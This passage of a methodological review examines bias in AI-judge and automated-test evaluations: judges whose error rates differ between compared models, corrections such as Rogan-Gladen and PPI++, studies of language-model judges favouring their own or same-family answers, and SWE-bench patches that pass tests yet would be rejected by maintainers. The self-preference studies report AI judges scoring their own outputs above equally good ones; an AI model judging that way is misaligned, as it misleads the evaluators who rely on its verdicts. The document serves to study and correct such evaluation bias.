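$$\frac{\theta_A(Se_A - Se_B) - (1 - \theta_A)(Sp_A - Sp_B)}{J_B}.$$

The numerator is the change in the judge's signed error on A's answers when B's error rates replace A's own. Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ uses another model's gold-standard labels, it is unbiased only when it weights the judge's marks by 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan-Gladen. In a simulation with a true gap of 5 points between the models and a J of 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the true gap than the uncorrected marks did.

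### A reversed result in biology

Fiedler also compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key as the gold standard and estimated the judges' error rates on a random third of the questions.

On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen. It accepted 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 99% of Qwen's. It also accepted most of both models' wrong answers.

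| Method (biology, Mistral Large as judge) | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but the judge scored it much lower, and the shared correction made this error much worse. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to use.

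PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. The intervals for the judge's error rates imply that Gemma happened to be about 13 points ahead on the one-third of questions set aside for calibration. When J is low, PPI++ relies mostly on the gold-standard labels, so its estimate reflected that chance lead.

Some of the judge's apparent errors may arise because it was told to assess whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key records only the final choice. If Gemma 3 sometimes reached the right answer through thin or faulty reasoning, a judge that followed its instructions would reject the response, and Fiedler's analysis would count the rejection as a mistake. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, accepted the same share of Gemma 3's correct biology answers (74.6%), which suggests that the rejections stem from the responses themselves.

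### Equal J does not mean equal error

Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. Fiedler acknowledges that an interval that includes zero is weaker reassurance. One reason is that J adds sensitivity and specificity, so differences in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60% for model A, and 80% and 70% for model B. J is 0.5 for both. If both models are right 70% of the time, the judge accepts 75% of A's answers and 65% of B's, and correcting both with the same error rates gives a 20-point gap between equally accurate models.

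Something similar happened on the engineering questions. Mistral Large rejected 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, but its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but the shared correction estimated it at 20.8, with an interval from 12.2 to 31.9.

Fiedler reports eight comparisons, from two judges and four subjects. The interval from the shared correction missed the true difference in six of them. The difference in J gave a warning in two of those six. Checking sensitivity and specificity separately would have given a warning in four of the six, with no false alarms in the two comparisons where the interval contained the true difference. PPI++, with the same number of gold-standard labels divided between the models, missed the true difference once.

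### When the groups are prompts

In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied how the same six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under different prompts. Some follow-up prompts only asked the model to reconsider, while others pressed it, for example by insisting that the film existed. An automatic scorer then decided whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented thing, using fixed rules for the clear cases and a language model for the rest.

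In an audit of 288 responses, the scorer's F1 was 0.916. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged responses that deserved the flag, and 1 is perfect. That looks good, but the errors were unevenly spread across prompts:

| Prompt condition | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Signed error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 7 of 21 (33.3%) | 0 of 27 | +14.6 |
| Soft cue | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 3 of 10 | −4.2 |
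| Neutral | 1 of 25 (4.0%) | 0 of 23 | +2.1 |
| Existence | 3 of 32 (9.4%) | 1 of 16 | +4.2 |
| Confidence | 5 of 28 (17.9%) | 0 of 20 | +10.4 |
| Authority | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 0 of 28 | +2.1 |

These differences could be due to chance. A joint test of equal false-positive rates gave p = 0.11, and the largest difference between two prompts was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would take about 292 responses without an unsupported claim under each prompt, and this audit had 20 to 38.

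The better evidence comes from a matched audit that labelled the responses to four follow-up prompts for each of 300 combinations of model and question. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims over the neutral prompt by 9.3 points when measured with the automatic scorer, but by only 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to 7.8) when measured with the reference labels. The scorer had overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8).

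Another comparison was between the neutral prompt and one that also insisted that the invented thing existed and asked for an unhedged answer. There the effect fell from 11.3 points to 7.0. In a third comparison it barely changed, from −16.3 to −16.7. A scorer that is adequate for one comparison can thus be misleading for another. Crayton calls the analysis exploratory, and the 7-point overstatement is borderline significant after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons.

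The reference labels are also open to doubt because they came from a language model, Mistral Large 3. A second language model labelled the same 1,200 responses, and its labels differed on 57. Its labels also showed a rise of 2.3 points in the first comparison. But in the second they showed a rise of 10.7, close to the scorer's 11.3, so the size of the scorer's error there depends on which model's labels are right. Both models could also make the same mistake, as the nine judges in Kohli's study often did. Changing seven labels would be enough to erase the 2.3-point rise. A sample of human labels would help resolve these doubts, but Crayton didn't collect one.

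Correcting for the scorer's errors was no substitute for labelling the matched responses. Crayton applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to the second comparison, estimating error rates separately for each prompt from 48 responses. The corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The reference labels alone gave an estimate of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

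### Self-preference with quality held fixed

A judge shows self-preference if it marks its own answers higher than equally good answers from other models. This is differential functioning, with the judge's own answers as one group and other models' answers as the other. High marks for its own answers may only reflect impact, meaning a real difference in quality, and marks above those of human raters may only show that the judge is lenient towards all answers. A convincing study needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, and the judge's marks for other models' answers.

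Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to measure quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then graded all the answers, and three trained annotators rated each answer too. Leaving out a term for the aspect of quality, such as completeness, the model for judge $j$ is

$$\text{judge's mark} = \delta_j + \beta_j \times \text{human mark} + \gamma_j \times \text{own answer} + \lambda_j \times \text{same family} + \text{error}.$$

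The intercept $\delta_j$ accounts for the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge follows the human marks. $\gamma_j$ measures self-preference, and $\lambda_j$ measures preference for other models from the judge's family.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, comparable to a difference of 0.02 when most average marks lay between 0.9 and 1, but still enough to matter when comparing models as close as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

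Noise in the human marks could produce some of this. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators averaged only 0.28, which implies a reliability of about 0.54 for the mean of three ratings. By Kelley's formula, if a judge's own answers are really 0.04 better than the others, about 0.018 of that advantage will remain after the adjustment and look like self-preference. Strong models would then seem to favour their own answers and weak ones to underrate theirs, which is roughly the pattern in the results. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge the risk. When they dropped the answers of the two weakest models, the self-preference estimates shrank slightly, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed significant.

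Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the human ratings with the combined verdict of three other language models. They measured self-preference as the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the panel prefers that judge's answer. On 500 general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. The difference is −2.2 percentage points, so Qwen showed no self-preference by this measure.

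Small models scored far higher. Against Llama-3.1-70B, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points, and one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference. But a small model may be unable to tell good answers from bad. If the panel preferred its answers only 5% of the time, a judge that flipped a coin would pick them 50% of the time and score 45 points without favouring any model. Having the small model judge pairs written by other models, with an equally large gap in quality, could separate the two explanations. The $\beta_j$ term in *Play Favorites* serves roughly this purpose.

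The panel agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons. The overall win rates were closer, at 66% from the panel and 63% from the annotators, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. They would not cancel out if the panel consistently favored one model's style.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, needed no outside measure of quality for their main estimate. Judges from four families of open models compared answers from the same four families, and every judge saw every pair in both orders. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures family preference only. The obvious calculation compares how often a judge picks its own family with how often it picks the others. This mostly measures how good the family's answers are (the correlation with estimated ability was 0.95). Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and compared the judges:

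| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family preference (points) | Obvious calculation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi families had the same preference, although the obvious calculation makes Qwen look very biased and Yi impartial. Guessing can't explain the Gemma result, because a judge that guessed would move towards 50%, and Gemma's own judge went past 50%.

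Awuni and colleagues also added human verdicts on 248 pairs to their regression, and the family coefficient hardly changed (from 0.370 to 0.382). Adjusting for quality could hardly have changed the result, because all four judges saw all of those pairs, so quality was already balanced between same-family and other judges. A more informative test would check whether a judge agrees with humans less often when its own family is in the pair. If it agreed just as often, its extra support for its own family's answers might reflect a better understanding of them.

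If all four judges shared a bias toward one family, the study could not distinguish it from a real difference in quality. The study may also understate the preference, because it counted a case as a tie when the judge changed its choice after the answers swapped places. This happened in 55.4% of cases. Among the consistent choices, the overall preference was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 when the ties are included, but those pairs are not a random sample.

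Familiarity may be part of the cause. Judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable per token, and adjusting for this cut the family coefficient by 61%. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting both models' answers in one style reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The rewriting may also have narrowed the quality gap between the answers, which would lower the score of a judge that guesses.

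| | What holds quality fixed | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Human marks | The marks are accurate enough, and judges share the annotators' other tastes | About 0.02 where most average marks are 0.9 to 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Verdicts of three other language models | The panel is impartial, and the judge is as discerning as the panel | 0.4 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 21.6 for Llama-3.1-8B when paired with each other |
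| Awuni and colleagues | The same answers, seen by judges from other families | The other judges have no shared bias | 3.4 to 8.4 points |

The three results are on different scales and come from different models, so they don't give a single figure for self-preference. A judge also doesn't always favor models from its own family. In Fiedler's biology data, Gemma 4 31B accepted 66.7% of Gemma 3's answers, although 76.6% were correct, and 78.2% of Qwen's, although only 71.8% were correct.

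### Passing tests as a label for correct software

Programming benchmarks usually replace the judge with automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified gives an AI model a real problem from an open-source project and counts it as solved if the model's proposed change to the code passes the project's tests. But the projects' maintainers also want code that is readable and doesn't break anything else.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by people, without being told which were which. The human patches were the original solutions, which the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers would have accepted 68% of them. METR's figures imply that they accepted just under 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than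 human* reports that they rejected between half and two-thirds of these, depending on the model.

Whether the tests favour AI over people depends on which verdict is the gold standard. If it is the new reviews, the tests overstated approval by about the same amount for both groups. All the human patches passed the tests but only 68% were approved, a gap of 32 points, compared with 34.9 points for AI patches. If it is the projects' original decisions, every human patch was good, the tests made no errors on them, and the 32% rejection rate in the new reviews shows how much maintainers' opinions vary.

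METR takes a position close to the second. It divides the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, and the tests' pass rates for AI patches are still 24.2 points too high after this adjustment. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the maintainers' sensitivity set to 68% and their specificity to 100%. It assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch and that they wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

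The data can't show whether tests catch bad human patches better than bad AI patches, because every human patch in the sample had already been accepted. METR also cautions against directly comparing models with human developers, since the models had one attempt while developers usually revise their work after feedback.

Comparisons between AI models are closer to what a benchmark is for, and here the label matters a good deal. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it succeeds half the time:

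| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when judged by the tests but joint last when judged by the maintainers, who often objected to the quality of its code. The horizon estimates are rough because most of the tasks were of similar length and METR had to extrapolate, so the exact order could change. Newer models might also do better.

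The gap between tests and maintainers varied by project too, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so a severe reviewer could produce the same gap as unusually lenient tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found an even larger gap in a small study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the 15 patches that METR's staff reviewed was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, a flaw that maintainers in the later study were told to ignore, and one also failed to do what the task required. The two studies therefore defined an acceptable patch differently, and the stricter definition gave the lower rate.

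Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. In METR's later study, this happened on 1 of the 27 problems that maintainers checked, though the sample wasn't random. Such tests would favour any model trained on the original solution, because it would be more likely to produce a solution that passes.

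### An order of work for evaluators

Fiedler and Crayton both end with advice for evaluators. Put together with the methods for gold-standard subsamples, it gives this sequence:

1. Declare the comparison. Before seeing any results, write down the outcome, the two models or prompts (the arms), the population of questions and the largest distortion that would be acceptable. Check that the outcome means the same thing in both arms. One of Crayton's prompts allowed the model to treat the invented film as hypothetical, which makes an invented plot a reasonable answer. No correction to the scorer can repair that comparison.
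2. Audit matched cases in every arm. Draw questions at random and collect gold-standard labels for both arms' answers to each one, from raters who don't know the automatic label or which result the evaluator expects. Keep any collection of difficult cases separate. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.669 on a sample chosen for difficulty.
3. Test for equal error. Estimate the difference in signed error between the arms, and compare its whole confidence interval with the acceptable distortion. With 300 matched cases, Crayton's interval extended about 6 points either side of the estimate, and narrowing that to 3 points would take about 1,100. Anyone who hopes to share error rates between arms should also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.
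4. Correct within arms. Use prediction-powered inference with each arm's own labels. If the gold standard covers every case, use it directly.
5. Report the interval. It should include the uncertainty from the audit as well as from the choice of questions. When resampling questions to calculate it, keep both arms' answers to a question together. Publish the uncorrected result and the error counts for each arm alongside it.

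Suppose a judge scores one model 6 points above another on 2,000 questions, with an interval from about 4 to 8. In an audit of 300 of those questions, the judge's signed error is 4 points higher for the leading model. If the audit is as precise as Crayton's, the corrected lead is 2 points, with an interval from about −4 to 8. The evaluator needs more gold-standard labels to tell which model is better.
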